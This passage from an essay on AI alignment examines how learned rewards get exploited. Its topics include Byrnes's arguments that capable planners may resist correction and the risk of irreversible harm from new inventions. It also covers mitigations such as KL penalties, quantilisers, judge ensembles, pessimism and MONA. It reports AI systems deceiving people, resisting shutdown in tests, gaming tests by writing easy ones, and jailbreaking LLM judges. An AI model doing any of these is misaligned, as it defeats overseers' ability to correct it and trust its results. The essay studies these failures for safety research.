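Byrnes objects that the outer level can only choose among the rewards available to it. An agent that maximises steps on a fitness tracker could strap the tracker to a paint shaker, and one that maximises actual exercise could force the user to exercise. If every combination of a hundred measurements leads to behaviour like this, the space of possible rewards is "a 100-dimensional snake pit", and a clever method for choosing among them doesn't help. An agent could also exploit the feedback by pressuring or deceiving people into giving a good rating.

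Some readers of Byrnes's post weren't persuaded, and one replied that ordinary human feedback would fix examples like the forced exercise, since the user would object. This seems right for failures that users notice early. The snake-pit argument is about what would happen if an agent fully maximised each reward, but Silver and Sutton want to change the reward long before that. Byrnes partly accepts this. An agent that keeps learning is corrected after each new kind of action, so only special cases escape correction, mainly actions that can't be undone and situations that the agent deliberately avoids.

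User feedback works less well when users like the error, as some did when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flattering. In the notation above, $F$ is then a poor measure of what is good for users, and adjusting $\theta$ to increase $F$ can't fix that.

Another commenter argued that patches would keep failing and capabilities would stall until developers found a lasting solution. If each new generation of AI systems that do research produced papers that looked good but didn't work, nobody could use those papers to build better systems.

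Byrnes doubts that progress would stall, because people can often wait and see whether something worked. Someone could give an AI $100,000, promise to reward it if it makes a billion, and spend a year checking for fraud before pressing the reward button. Similarly, most people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. On this view, correction will keep working well enough to make money until an AI can seize the button. Byrnes thinks it would not work for AI alignment research, where experts have disagreed for years about which arguments are sound, so the reward would go to whatever convinced them. The commenter was more optimistic, because checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one.

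Another commenter expected patches to work in all the cases that developers test and fail only in more extreme ones. Someone else replied that the outcome would then depend on when the patches failed. An early failure would force companies to invest in better methods, and a late one might come after AI systems had helped to find those methods. The dangerous time for a failure would be in between, when AI can automate research on capabilities but not yet on alignment. The first commenter answered that even early failures would help only if companies learned from them, and saw little sign that they do.

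## Why might new technologies with broad effects be harder to correct for?

In the 2023 reply to LeCun, Byrnes gives only a couple of sentences to the claim that invention would greatly widen an AI's options. They don't explain why engineers couldn't deal with the resulting errors as they deal with others. Byrnes's later essays suggest several reasons, which are easier to weigh as separate claims:

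1. A new technology is unlike the examples that trained the score.
2. Its effects touch many things people value, so an omission in the score costs more.
3. People may be unable to judge the plan, so they can't label it reliably.
4. Some harms are permanent, so a correction after the first use comes too late.
5. A capable planner may foresee the correction and plan around it.

We can expect errors in a learned score for new technologies because they are unfamiliar and lack good labels. Broad effects and permanent harm make an error more damaging, but this would be equally true if a person had written the score by hand. The concern that an agent will plan to avoid correction also assumes that it understands its overseers and has goals that their correction would frustrate.

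### New designs and new effects

A new design isn't necessarily hard to judge. A painkiller may be a molecule that no chemist has made before, but doctors would still judge it by pain relief, side effects, addiction and cost. It helps to split the score into two parts:

$$\hat r(x) = \hat g(\hat h(x))$$

Here $x$ is the design, $\hat h$ predicts its effects, and $\hat g$ rates those effects. The strange molecule may be far outside the training data for $\hat h$ even though its effects are well within the training data for $\hat g$.

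The two parts also differ in how people can correct them. If $\hat h$ is wrong about the painkiller, a trial will show it. Byrnes makes a similar point in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), a review of the debate over whether an AI's good behaviour would survive a large increase in its abilities. In any field, people can test whether a plan works, but they have no comparable test of whether the result is good. For example, Lean could confirm that the new 3-SAT algorithm was correct, but not that people are better off with it.

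Sometimes a new technology's important effect is also new. Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants in the 1930s because they were neither flammable nor very toxic. Nobody choosing a refrigerant then had reason to ask about the ozone layer, and chemists did not warn of the danger until 1974. A score trained on earlier refrigerants would not have accounted for it either.

### Proteins designed against a learned score

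Designers of molecules, proteins and materials already search for new things against learned scores, and they can measure the results afterwards. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, review the version of this task in which nobody can take new measurements during the search. The designers start with $N$ designs $x_i$ and a measured property $y_i$ for each. They fit a neural network $\hat f$ to these measurements, then improve a design by repeatedly following the network's gradient:

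$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla \hat f(x_t)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of each step. The network is a learned objective, and Kim and colleagues call the exploitation of its errors "objective hacking". Designers work this way when measurements are very expensive, as in drug discovery, where a single measurement may be a clinical trial. If they can afford more measurements, they deliberately test promising designs for which the network's predictions are uncertain, and use the results to improve the network. Without further tests, they have to be wary of those designs.

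A network's average error doesn't determine whether it picks a good design. For example, a network that overrates every design by exactly 10 units has a mean squared error of 100 but still picks the best one. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) proves better guarantees for networks that learn to rank designs than for those that learn to predict their exact values. But ranking alone doesn't solve the problem, because the paper identifies the mismatch between the training data and the near-optimal designs as the main source of error.

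Experiments on GB1, a small piece of a bacterial protein that binds to antibodies, show how large this problem can be. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a mutation replaces one of them with another. A chain of GB1's length has more than $10^{70}$ possible sequences. Researchers had measured the binding of nearly all versions with one or two mutations and used the data to train neural networks. *Neural networks to learn protein sequence–function relationships from deep mutational scanning data* (2021) tested five designs with 10 to 50 mutations. Only the design closest to the natural protein was soluble.

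Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023), in *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, repeated the test on a much larger scale. They used eight predictors, from a simple linear model to networks that take the protein's structure into account, to search for high-scoring sequences with 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 mutations. They kept 41 designs for each combination of predictor and number of mutations, nearly 2,000 in all. They then produced the proteins in yeast cells and measured whether each one appeared on the cell's surface, a rough sign that it folds properly, and whether it bound to the antibody.

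In this screen, nearly all the designs with 5 or 10 mutations from the two simplest models bound more strongly than the natural protein. So the search could go up to five times as far as the training data and still find real improvements. Beyond that, the success rate fell sharply. The most distant design that still worked had 20 mutations, and it bound much more weakly than the natural protein.

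At greater distances, the more sophisticated networks often produced proteins that folded but did not bind, even though the search had tried to maximise binding. Fahlberg and colleagues retested ten such designs with 40 to 50 mutations, and nine appeared on the cell surface at least as well as the natural protein.

An ordinary accuracy test would have favoured the wrong models. The structure-based network was the best at finding the top 100 among 121,174 versions with four mutations, but it did worse than the simple models at designing proteins with more mutations. Because of random differences in training, a hundred copies of one network made similar predictions up to two mutations but diverged beyond that, and some predicted implausibly extreme values. Designs based on the median of all the copies' predictions, or on a deliberately low estimate, worked about as well as those from the simple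 models.

Even some of the successful designs might not have been what a chemist wanted, because they gave a stronger signal than the natural protein without a significantly better affinity for the antibody. Fahlberg and colleagues suspect that the original measurements partly reflected how slowly a protein separates from the antibody, and that the networks learned to make this separation slower.

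This evidence comes from one small protein, but it suggests that models can sometimes make useful predictions beyond their training data. It also shows that how far those predictions remain reliable can differ a lot between models trained on the same data, and that people may find the limit only by making the designs. The experiment tests only $\hat h$, the prediction of an effect, because the researchers were looking for the same property in every sequence, however strange. An equivalent test of $\hat g$ would need many technologies with society-wide effects and a reliable measure of whether each was good for people, and it is hard to see how anyone could run it.

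### Failed inventions and dangerous ones

The bad protein designs did no harm because they simply didn't bind. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes considers a similar objection about language models. If developers optimise one too hard against a reward model, it may print the same word over and over, becoming less capable rather than more dangerous. If exploited errors usually produce nonsense, they will rarely produce a working technology with terrible effects.

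Byrnes replies that this reflects the weakness of today's reinforcement learning. An AI that could really invent things would have to carry out unprecedented plans successfully on the first try, as people did with the moon landing. A bad reward would then produce a competent agent with strange goals. In the notation above, $\hat h$ would be accurate but $\hat g$ would still be wrong.

The objection is convincing for proteins and chatbots, but it gets weaker as a system gets better at inventing. Each failed experiment helps correct $\hat h$, so in time fewer inventions fail. The same experiments do much less to correct $\hat g$ unless somebody also judges the results.

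### Can familiar values judge an unfamiliar world?

Byrnes illustrates the problem with a fictional designer called Ev, who gave humans their innate drives 100,000 years ago and tested those drives in Africa. A taste for sweet food led people to eat well there. Their descendants invented ice cream and Coca-Cola, and the same taste now leads them to foods and drinks that Ev never considered. Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift, because people's own inventions changed the options available to them.

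One reader was more optimistic because AI seems to improve gradually. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can adapt their methods along the way. Byrnes answered that people's brains have hardly changed in 100,000 years, yet their options have changed enormously. An AI that keeps inventing could therefore come to face options unlike those in its training examples, even if no one releases a new model.

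Byrnes attributes the opposing view to Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope, who argue that people can judge far more than they can make. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to create a super-plague but is firmly against creating one. Human feedback could therefore teach an AI what people want from technologies that nobody can build yet, and the AI could ask when it was unsure. This seems right whenever someone can describe the important effects in familiar terms. Knowing that the plague would kill millions of people is enough to reject it, even if the biology is new.

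Byrnes discusses harder cases in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). Concepts such as "helpful" and "human flourishing" are loose bundles of associations, and an unusual option can fit some of those associations but not others. For example, a person deciding whether it is helpful to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith would think about it and consult their own feelings. Byrnes expects that an AI without human-like social instincts would have nothing equivalent to consult, and might settle the question almost at random. New technology would create more such cases, because judging it also requires judging the future world in which people already use it, where different concepts may seem natural.

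Current language models are the best evidence against this claim. They know a great deal about what people care about, and they can sensibly judge whether a science-fiction scenario would be good. Byrnes replies that such scenarios aren't really unfamiliar, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. A truly unfamiliar scenario, he says, would be more like today's world to an ancient Egyptian. That is a fair point, but it makes the claim hard to test, since any scenario a tester can easily describe probably resembles something people have already written about.

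A commenter on the same essay pointed out that models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases. The commenter also doubted that human instincts are the gold standard, since for most of history almost nobody objected to the slavery around them. Much of the later change in attitudes came through culture and argument, which a language model can learn from.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith makes a related argument using image classifiers. They recognise cats differently from people, and adversarial examples can fool them, but they handle most new photographs well. Similarly, an AI has to be safe in the dangerous situations it actually meets, not right about every imaginable one. Carlsmith adds that systems that might destroy the world should meet a radically higher standard of reliability. The comparison also fits a planner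 less well, because a plan chosen from a huge number for its high score is more like an adversarial example than a new photograph.

Knowledge of human concerns doesn't protect a judge from this kind of search. In 2026, Byrnes imagined paying a smart, resourceful person to spend years practising how to get the highest possible score from a language model acting as judge. Byrnes expected the person to end up with a very good jailbreak, an input that gets a model to break its own rules. The judges that accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer give this some support, although stronger models mostly resisted that particular trick.

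### Effects that reach many concerns

Suppose a learned score omits 2% of the things people care about. A plan that affects five of those things at random has about a 10% chance of affecting at least one that the score omits, while a plan that affects a hundred has about an 87% chance. The search will also sacrifice anything the score omits whenever doing so improves the score.

Broad use also makes errors harder to notice. If a thousand towns each adopt a different plan, a bad plan harms only one town, and people can see that the others are doing better. If every town adopts the same technology at once, people have no town without it to use as a comparison.

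A plan that does damage in many places is more likely to damage something the score includes. Suppose that the score leaves out half of what people value, and that a harmful plan damages ten things at random. Only about one such plan in a thousand would damage nothing that the score includes. Breadth therefore gives some protection, but a search through a million such plans would still find about a thousand that the score doesn't penalise. Breadth also helps little when a plan does great damage to one thing that the score ignores.

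Officials who approved refrigerants from a written checklist could have overlooked the ozone layer just as easily, but other people could have read the checklist and seen what was missing.

### Plans that people can't judge

Developers could reduce the errors in $\hat g$ by asking people to label plans for new technologies before anyone carries them out, but people may be unable to check the predicted results. Suppose an AI proposes to release an engineered microbe that eats plastic in the sea. Most people could say ten years later whether they liked the result, but today they would have to trust the prediction. If they rate the plan by how convincing it looks, a network trained on their ratings will learn to predict how convincing plans look.

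When one person can't judge a plan, the usual answer is independent review, but its value depends on whether the reviewers make different mistakes. Two reviewers who each miss 1% of bad plans would together miss only one in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but still 1% if they missed the same plans. Repeated attempts also weaken a review. If a panel wrongly approves 1% of bad plans and a planner submits 300 different bad plans, the chance that the panel approves at least one is 95%, assuming independent errors. Reviewers can avoid most of this risk by limiting the number of attempts and treating each rejection as a reason to distrust the planner.

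AI systems could do some of the reviewing, but in *Foom & Doom 2* Byrnes explains why that might not be enough. Suppose an AI has spent six months developing the strategy for a new company. A weaker AI that checks 0.1% of its decisions would lack the knowledge behind them, so Byrnes thinks it would have to redo most of the project to judge even one. If a reviewer did learn all the same new ideas, its goals might change as well.

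Byrnes's argument seems too pessimistic about review in general. Auditors catch fraud in companies they couldn't run, because false accounts often contradict a bank statement or a stock count. The argument is stronger where no such outside record exists, as with a forecast of what a technology will do to society in twenty years. Byrnes supports it with reasoning, not experiments, so we can't use it to estimate how quickly review gets worse as the reviewed system gets more capable.

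### Harm that can't be undone

People can recover from most of the errors described so far if they can correct the score after seeing what a technology does. The main exception is an action that can't be undone. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* gives the examples of an AI that edits its own reward function and an AI that creates another powerful AI. An engineered organism that spreads by itself might be a more familiar case.

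Even if irreversible errors are rare, the chance of at least one grows with the number of new technologies. Suppose, for illustration, that a score badly overrates one new technology in a hundred, and one in ten of those does permanent damage. The risk per technology is 0.1%, but after a thousand technologies, the chance of at least one permanent disaster is 63%. A faster inventor therefore needs a more reliable score to keep the same total risk.

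The best reply to this claim is that new technologies can be tested in stages. Medicines go to a few volunteers before they go to millions of patients, and an AI's inventions could be introduced the same way. A trial can prevent irreversible harm to society by limiting a mistake to the participants, but only if the harm shows up in time. Suppose a thousand people try a technology, the number of users doubles every six months, and the harm takes five years to appear. By then there are about a million users. Waiting five years before the first expansion would avoid this, but it would delay wider use by five years. Trials work less well for anything that copies itself, and for knowledge that nobody can take back once it is public.

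In *Perils*, Byrnes expects that a cautious AI, limited to familiar actions or needing human approval, couldn't compete with the dangerous AIs that some people will eventually build without such limits. This claim is as much about politics and competition as about learned scores. Competition doesn't always defeat caution, since regulators make drug companies wait for trials, but it might if the technology gave one country or company a decisive military advantage.

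Simulation lets people observe failures without suffering them. It is very useful when the simulator is accurate, as it may be for the strength of a bridge. But a planner can exploit a simulator's errors too, as the Doom controllers did, so engineers would do better to check finished plans in a separate simulator that the planner cannot access. Simulating a society's response to a new technology is much harder, because people also invent new uses for it. Byrnes favours testing AI systems before release but doubts that it can give high confidence. Although people have seen an enormous amount of human behaviour, Byrnes still feels radically uncertain about what humanity will be like in the future.

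### Planning around correction

The claims so far would apply even to a machine that did nothing to resist correction. Byrnes also expects a capable planner to work around its programmers, and in the 2025 reply to Silver and Sutton compares this to bringing a packed lunch in case the cafeteria is closed. In 2026, Byrnes argued that programmers can always respond with another patch when a game-playing program exploits a bug, but not if a planner can anticipate the patch and prevent it.

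An AI can invent something without resisting correction. It can resist only if it cares about results that come after the correction, understands that people might intervene, and has some way to stop them. Byrnes gives the example of a man halfway through a long nuclear disarmament project. He would refuse a drug that made him blissfully content with the world as it is, because he wants the project to succeed. Byrnes considers such resistance a very strong default for capable agents but not inevitable, since people often welcome changes in their desires as they get older.

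Carlsmith sees more room to avoid it. Even an AI with some long-term ambition might follow instructions because it is strongly averse to certain actions, such as lying or resisting shutdown, or because its chances of success are poor. Many commercial tasks also require planning only years ahead. Carlsmith acknowledges that a planner might look for a harmful route its aversions don't cover, which is the nearest unblocked strategy problem again.

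There is little direct evidence about how often this would happen. When Carlsmith wrote the essay, AI systems had already deceived people and resisted shutdown in some tests, but mostly for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task. Carlsmith knew of no especially worrying case of an AI doing so to pursue a strange long-term goal of its own, but warned that this could change quickly. Claude Fable 5.2's tendency to cheat less when told it was in a benchmark falls far short of a plan to prevent correction.

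Rewarding only short-term results is one partial remedy. Byrnes agrees that an AI rewarded for improving someone's fitness over the next hour would have less reason to seize power than one rewarded for improving it over several years. But the short-term AI would also be worse at making long-term plans, and developing a new technology usually takes years.

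## Can limiting the search keep it away from the errors?

Rewarding only short-term results is one of several ways to restrain a search without first correcting the score. Developers can also stop the search early, keep it close to familiar behaviour, or penalise options whose scores may be wrong. These methods give up some of the benefit of searching, so their value depends on how much they protect against the score's errors.

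### Stopping early

The simplest method is to search less. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model answer school maths problems up to 512 times each and used a reward model to pick an answer. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had fallen to 71.5% by 512 answers, so stopping at the peak would have avoided the loss.

To find the peak, a developer has to check some answers against the truth. A modest sample would probably be enough, since the developer is choosing only one number and the peaks that Gao and colleagues measured were fairly flat. But the right number for one kind of question may be wrong for another. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, the same language model and reward model fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7% at 512 candidates.

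There is also a limit that no choice of $n$ can get around. As before, $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error, and $A$ is large when a good comparison model's answers are rare under the starting model. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method of choosing among the starting model's answers with the learned scores, and any achievable $A$ of at least 16, there is a case where the method falls short of the good model by at least

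$$\tfrac14\sqrt{A\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With a typical error of 0.1 and $A=25$, the shortfall is 0.125 for any method, regardless of computing power. Limiting the search can prevent needless losses, but it can't make up for information the reward model lacks.

### Staying close to a starting model

Developers of language models usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the starting model. To see what this protects against, suppose the starting model does some harmful thing with probability $p$ and the optimised model does it with probability $h$. The KL divergence must then be at least

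$$h\ln\frac{h}{p} + (1-h)\ln\frac{1-h}{1-p}$$

If $p$ is zero, $h$ must also be zero, because otherwise the divergence would be infinite. The limit gives weaker protection than it might seem to against harms that are merely rare. If $p$ is one in a million, a limit of 1 nat (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) still allows $h$ to reach about 9.5%, and a limit of 10 nats allows about 76%.

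The starting model also only imitates the people whose behaviour the designers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to the imitation doesn't guarantee staying close to the people. If people never do something but the imitation occasionally does, a system that copies the imitation exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitation and infinity from the people.

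They prove that this gap can be very large for an idealised imitator that assigns weight to every computable explanation of its training data, with more weight on shorter ones. One such explanation is "these people act normally until some new event happens, and then do whatever gets the highest score". Data from before the event can't rule this out. If the extra clause takes 20 bits to describe, the explanation keeps at least about a millionth of the weight of the normal one. An optimised system can wait for the event and then do whatever scores highest, for a one-off penalty of about 14 nats, however long it continues. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before run out slowly.

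Real language models are not ideal imitators, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on one, Mixtral. Mixtral wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and they trained the teacher to get positive replies from the student. A separate network scored each reply, giving an empty one a neutral 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The first few silences used much of the budget, but after that the original Mixtral also predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of it. The student stopped talking too, and each of its empty replies scored 0.5. When GPT-3.5 compared conversations, it chose the original Mixtral teacher over the trained one 89% of the time.

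The reward was too crude to deploy. The more useful finding is that the total budget matters, rather than the average per word. When conversations were longer but the total budget stayed at 20 nats, a larger share of the teacher's turns were empty.

Cohen and colleagues propose a stricter imitator. It uses several plausible models of the people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If any of these models gives an action zero probability, the optimised system can't take it. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder becomes the probability that the system asks for help. The resulting limit is at least as tight as one based on the people themselves, provided that one of the models is accurate. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator at a realistic scale. Cohen and colleagues also accept that it would limit how far a system could surpass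 people, and they expect "decently-superhuman" performance at best.

A different penalty copes better with extreme scores. Under a KL penalty of strength 1, an answer that scores 10 points higher than another has its probability multiplied by an extra factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Huang and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence, for which the best policy is

$$\pi(y) = \pi_0(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-c}{\beta}\right)$$

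where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multiplier on an answer's probability now grows in proportion to its score above $c$, not exponentially, so a huge error counts for much less. They prove that their version of this method achieves the best possible guarantee and, unlike best-of-n, never gets worse as the number of candidates grows. Yu and colleagues, who include one of the same researchers, consider it too conservative, because it penalises all unfamiliar answers alike and so rejects some that are slightly unusual but better. In most settings it struggled to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$.

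### Quantilisers

A quantiliser picks at random from the best-scoring part of a trusted distribution, which might describe what a person would do in the same situation. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in a paper summarised in *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the trusted distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten one. A random apple is very likely to be fine, but a search for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one.

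Let $\gamma(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the trusted distribution, and let $q$ be the fraction that the quantiliser keeps. An action in the top fraction gets probability $\gamma(a)/q$, and any other action gets zero. (An action on the boundary gets something in between.) If $H(a)\ge 0$ is the harm that the score overlooks, then

$$E_{\text{quantiliser}}[H] \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,H(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,E_\gamma[H]$$

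With $q=0.001$, a harm that occurs once in a million actions under the trusted distribution therefore occurs at most once in a thousand. This is the coverage bound again, with the factor fixed in advance, and it holds however wrong the score is.

Best-of-$n$ has the same kind of guarantee. Since it makes no action more than $n$ times as likely, the expected harm is at most $n$ times that of the trusted distribution. Best-of-1,000 and a quantiliser with $q=0.001$ have the same worst case, but the quantiliser's choice scores slightly better, lying on average 0.05% from the top of the distribution, compared with about 0.1% for best-of-1,000. Taylor proved that quantilising gets the highest expected score of any method with the same limit on harm.

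A quantiliser's guarantee is much stronger than that of a KL limit. A quantiliser with $q=0.001$ has a KL divergence of $\ln 1000$, about 6.9 nats, from the trusted distribution. A system that is only required to stay within 6.9 nats of that distribution could raise the probability of a harm from one in a million to about 55%. The quantiliser can't raise it above 0.1%, because it can multiply the probability of any action by at most 1000.

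*When to use quantilization*, an essay on Taylor's method, explains why a simple penalty on rare actions doesn't give the same protection. A system that maximises the score minus a penalty still settles on one action, so if that action is enormously harmful, the system takes it every time.

The essay also shows that the best method depends on what the score leaves out. Taylor's bound covers harms that the score overlooks. If the score can also overlook enormous benefits, a quantiliser might lose them by dropping the actions that produce them, and only exact imitation of the trusted distribution keeps any guarantee. If the overlooked harms are known to stay below a small limit, maximising the score may be the better choice.

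Repeated decisions cause another problem. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, and a person would take each with probability one in ten. The person would cause the disaster once in ten billion attempts. A quantiliser with $q=0.1$ that chooses each action separately could cause it every time, if each action has the highest score. Quantilising over whole plans avoids this, but then the designers need a trusted distribution over those plans.

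It is easy to quantilise single answers from a language model by drawing 10,000 and picking one at random from the ten with the highest scores. No answer is then more than 1,000 times as likely as it was under ordinary sampling. Training an agent to behave like a quantiliser is harder, and a commenter on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought calls it an open problem.

For invention, the main difficulty is that the useful plans are rare too. If useful plans have a total probability $u$ under the trusted distribution, and harmful plans with even higher scores have a total probability $p$, a quantiliser that keeps just these plans picks a harmful one with probability

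$$\frac{p}{p+u}$$

If harmful plans are a thousand times rarer than useful ones, the risk is about 0.1%. But if one plan in a billion would produce the new technology and one in a million is harmful, the risk is 99.9%. The ratio of useful to harmful plans is probably favourable for everyday tasks, since people often succeed at them and rarely do great harm, but nobody knows what it is for technologies that haven't been invented yet.

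### Panels of judges

All the methods so far restrict the search regardless of which scores are doubtful. A more selective approach is to score each option with several models and rely less on the result when they disagree. When Chang and colleagues added a planner to a reinforcement learning system, taking the lowest of ten critics' estimates removed most of the damage.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) analyses how much such a panel, or ensemble, can help language models. According to its review, early experiments found that ensembles often reduced overoptimisation. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles helped more when their members already differed before being trained as reward models. They also found that all the members shared some errors, which optimisation could still exploit.

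Suppose there are $J$ judges whose errors each have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

As $J$ grows, this falls towards $\rho\sigma^2$ but never below it. With $\rho=0.5$, an unlimited number of judges is only as good as two independent ones. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real judges were only as good as about one and a half independent ones.

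For a search over $K$ candidates, Afrin and Shihab prove that the winner's score is too high by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average, if the judges' average error has roughly normal tails, an effective variance of $v$ and no constant bias. With $\rho=0.5$, this bound is only 29% lower for an unlimited panel than for a single judge. The bound grows slowly with $K$, but the proof holds only if the tails stay roughly normal while the search adapts to the scores, and Afrin and Shihab don't claim that they do when a model trains against the panel.

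They also prove that scores alone can't reveal errors that all the judges share. Suppose every judge overrates long answers by one point. The scores would be the same if the judges were right and long answers really were one point better. Disagreement measures only the errors that differ between judges, which averaging reduces anyway. Judges who all agree may therefore still be wrong, and finding out requires an outside check, such as a known correct answer.

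Outside checks can take a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab devised a way to use known answers to certify a limit on the error, but with 80 pairs of answers the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

On 120 maths problems with 32 candidates each, a panel of five judges picked a correct answer only about 3 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges clearly beat a plain average. Only 41% of the problems had a correct candidate because the language model was weak, and a stronger model might give different results.

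### Penalties on unfamiliar options

If agreement can't be trusted, a system can instead mark down options unlike those on which the scores are known to work. The general form is

$$\hat r_{\text{cautious}}(x) = \hat r(x) - \lambda\,\alpha(x)$$

where $\alpha(x)$ estimates how unreliable the score is and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. Researchers call this pessimism, or a lower confidence bound, because the system acts as if the true value were near the bottom of its plausible range.

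Yu and colleagues estimate $\alpha$ with a second network, trained on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal activity. Its predictions tend to be worse on unusual answers, and they use the size of the error as the penalty. They trained the network only on answers to school maths problems, then also tried it on two other sets of questions. The table gives the peak accuracy, followed by the accuracy with 512 candidates.

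| Questions | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School maths | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| Competition maths | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| Varied reasoning tasks | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on school maths and also raised the peak. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best. That result is as much evidence that the reward model was poor there as that the penalty is good. Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long wrong answer that ignored the required format near the top of 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it to near the bottom.

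The versions of the second network that best predicted the reward model's activity also predicted it well on strange answers. This made them worse at recognising those answers, and accuracy fell by about two points.

Yudkowsky has a more general objection to relying on uncertainty estimates. The cautious score is itself a learned objective, so a wide search will look for options where the original score is too high and the estimated uncertainty is too low. Suppose one in a million options is badly overrated, and a penalty correctly blocks 99% of those. A search over ten million options then finds an unblocked one only 9.5% of the time, whereas without the penalty it would almost always find a badly overrated option. A search over a billion options still almost always finds one despite the penalty. On these assumptions, the penalty is still valuable because it allows a search a hundred times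 as wide for the same risk.

The tests by Yu and colleagues don't settle how serious this is, because they drew at most 512 answers from a model that had never been trained against the penalty. A model trained to get a high cautious score would have far more opportunity to find answers that the second network wrongly scores as ordinary.

Pessimism protects against what a system doesn't know about its goal, but not against a mistake in the goal itself. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that knows its goal depends in some way on human brains. Because it doesn't yet understand brains, it is cautious and listens when people object. Later it learns exactly how brains work and becomes certain about the goal as the programmers defined it. If that definition was wrong, and really implied giving people heroin, the AI is now certain of the wrong goal and has no reason to listen.

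### Guardrails and short-term approval

The guardrails in LeCun's design work differently, because they apply to each plan at the moment the machine considers it. In their strictest form, the planner looks for the cheapest plan whose predicted states all stay within fixed limits:

$$\min_{\text{plans}}\ \sum_t C(s_t) \quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i(s_t)\le 0 \ \text{ for every guardrail } i \text{ and time } t$$

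A guardrail might limit how fast a robot moves its arm near a person. No improvement elsewhere justifies breaking such a limit. But if the guardrail is only another term in the cost function, as LeCun's paper suggests, a big enough reduction in the other terms can outweigh it.

Guardrails help most against dangers that engineers can name and measure in advance. Even when engineers can write down the limit exactly, the planner checks it against predicted states, so an error in the world model can let a bad plan through, as happened with the Doom controllers. A motor that physically can't exceed a certain force doesn't have this weakness. For a guardrail such as "don't manipulate people", someone would have to train a network to recognise violations, and the planner could exploit that network's errors as it exploits the critic's. The search would also move to the nearest strategy that the guardrail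 didn't block.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that weakening optimisation across the board probably won't be worthwhile, because it makes a system worse at everything. It gives more support to limiting how far ahead a system optimises. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) does this by rewarding each step based only on its immediate result and an overseer's opinion of whether the step is a good idea.

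Suppose an AI writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and gets a reward when the program passes. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach it to write very easy tests, because the reward for passing also reinforces the step that made passing easy. Under MONA, the AI learns to write tests that the overseer approves of, and the later reward doesn't affect that learning. DeepMind reports that the method avoided this kind of multi-step exploitation in language model agents.

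Under MONA, the AI can still exploit an error within a single step, for example by writing a test that looks thorough but isn't. If a network predicts the overseer's approval, that network is a learned objective too. But judging one step is usually easier than judging a long plan, and the AI can no longer learn to set up an exploit over many steps that each look harmless.

The drawback is that the AI's long-term plans depend on the overseer's foresight. If a strange first step would lead to a breakthrough but the overseer can't see why, MONA doesn't reward the AI for taking it.

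### What does caution cost an inventor?

Byrnes raised this problem in the 2023 reply to LeCun. Byrnes thought a penalty for leaving familiar territory might be the start of a promising idea, but didn't know how to turn it into a workable plan. The obvious versions would cripple the AI's ability to learn new things, make new connections and do research.

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview about AI and science, LeCun says that a system unsure of an action's outcome should instead take the action, observe the result and correct its model, which he calls "a form of curiosity". Yu and colleagues adapted a method that rewards curiosity, changing the sign to turn the reward into a penalty. The same measure of unfamiliarity can help a scientist decide where to experiment or a cautious planner decide what to avoid.

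The steepness of the trade-off depends on how well that measure separates inventions from errors. Suppose a familiar option scores 10 with an unfamiliarity of 0, a real invention scores 30 with an unfamiliarity of 5, and a blind spot scores 60. If the blind spot has an unfamiliarity of 15, any $\lambda$ between 3 and 4 selects the invention. If its unfamiliarity is only 8, no value selects the invention. The planner picks the blind spot when $\lambda$ is below 6.25 and the familiar option when it is above.

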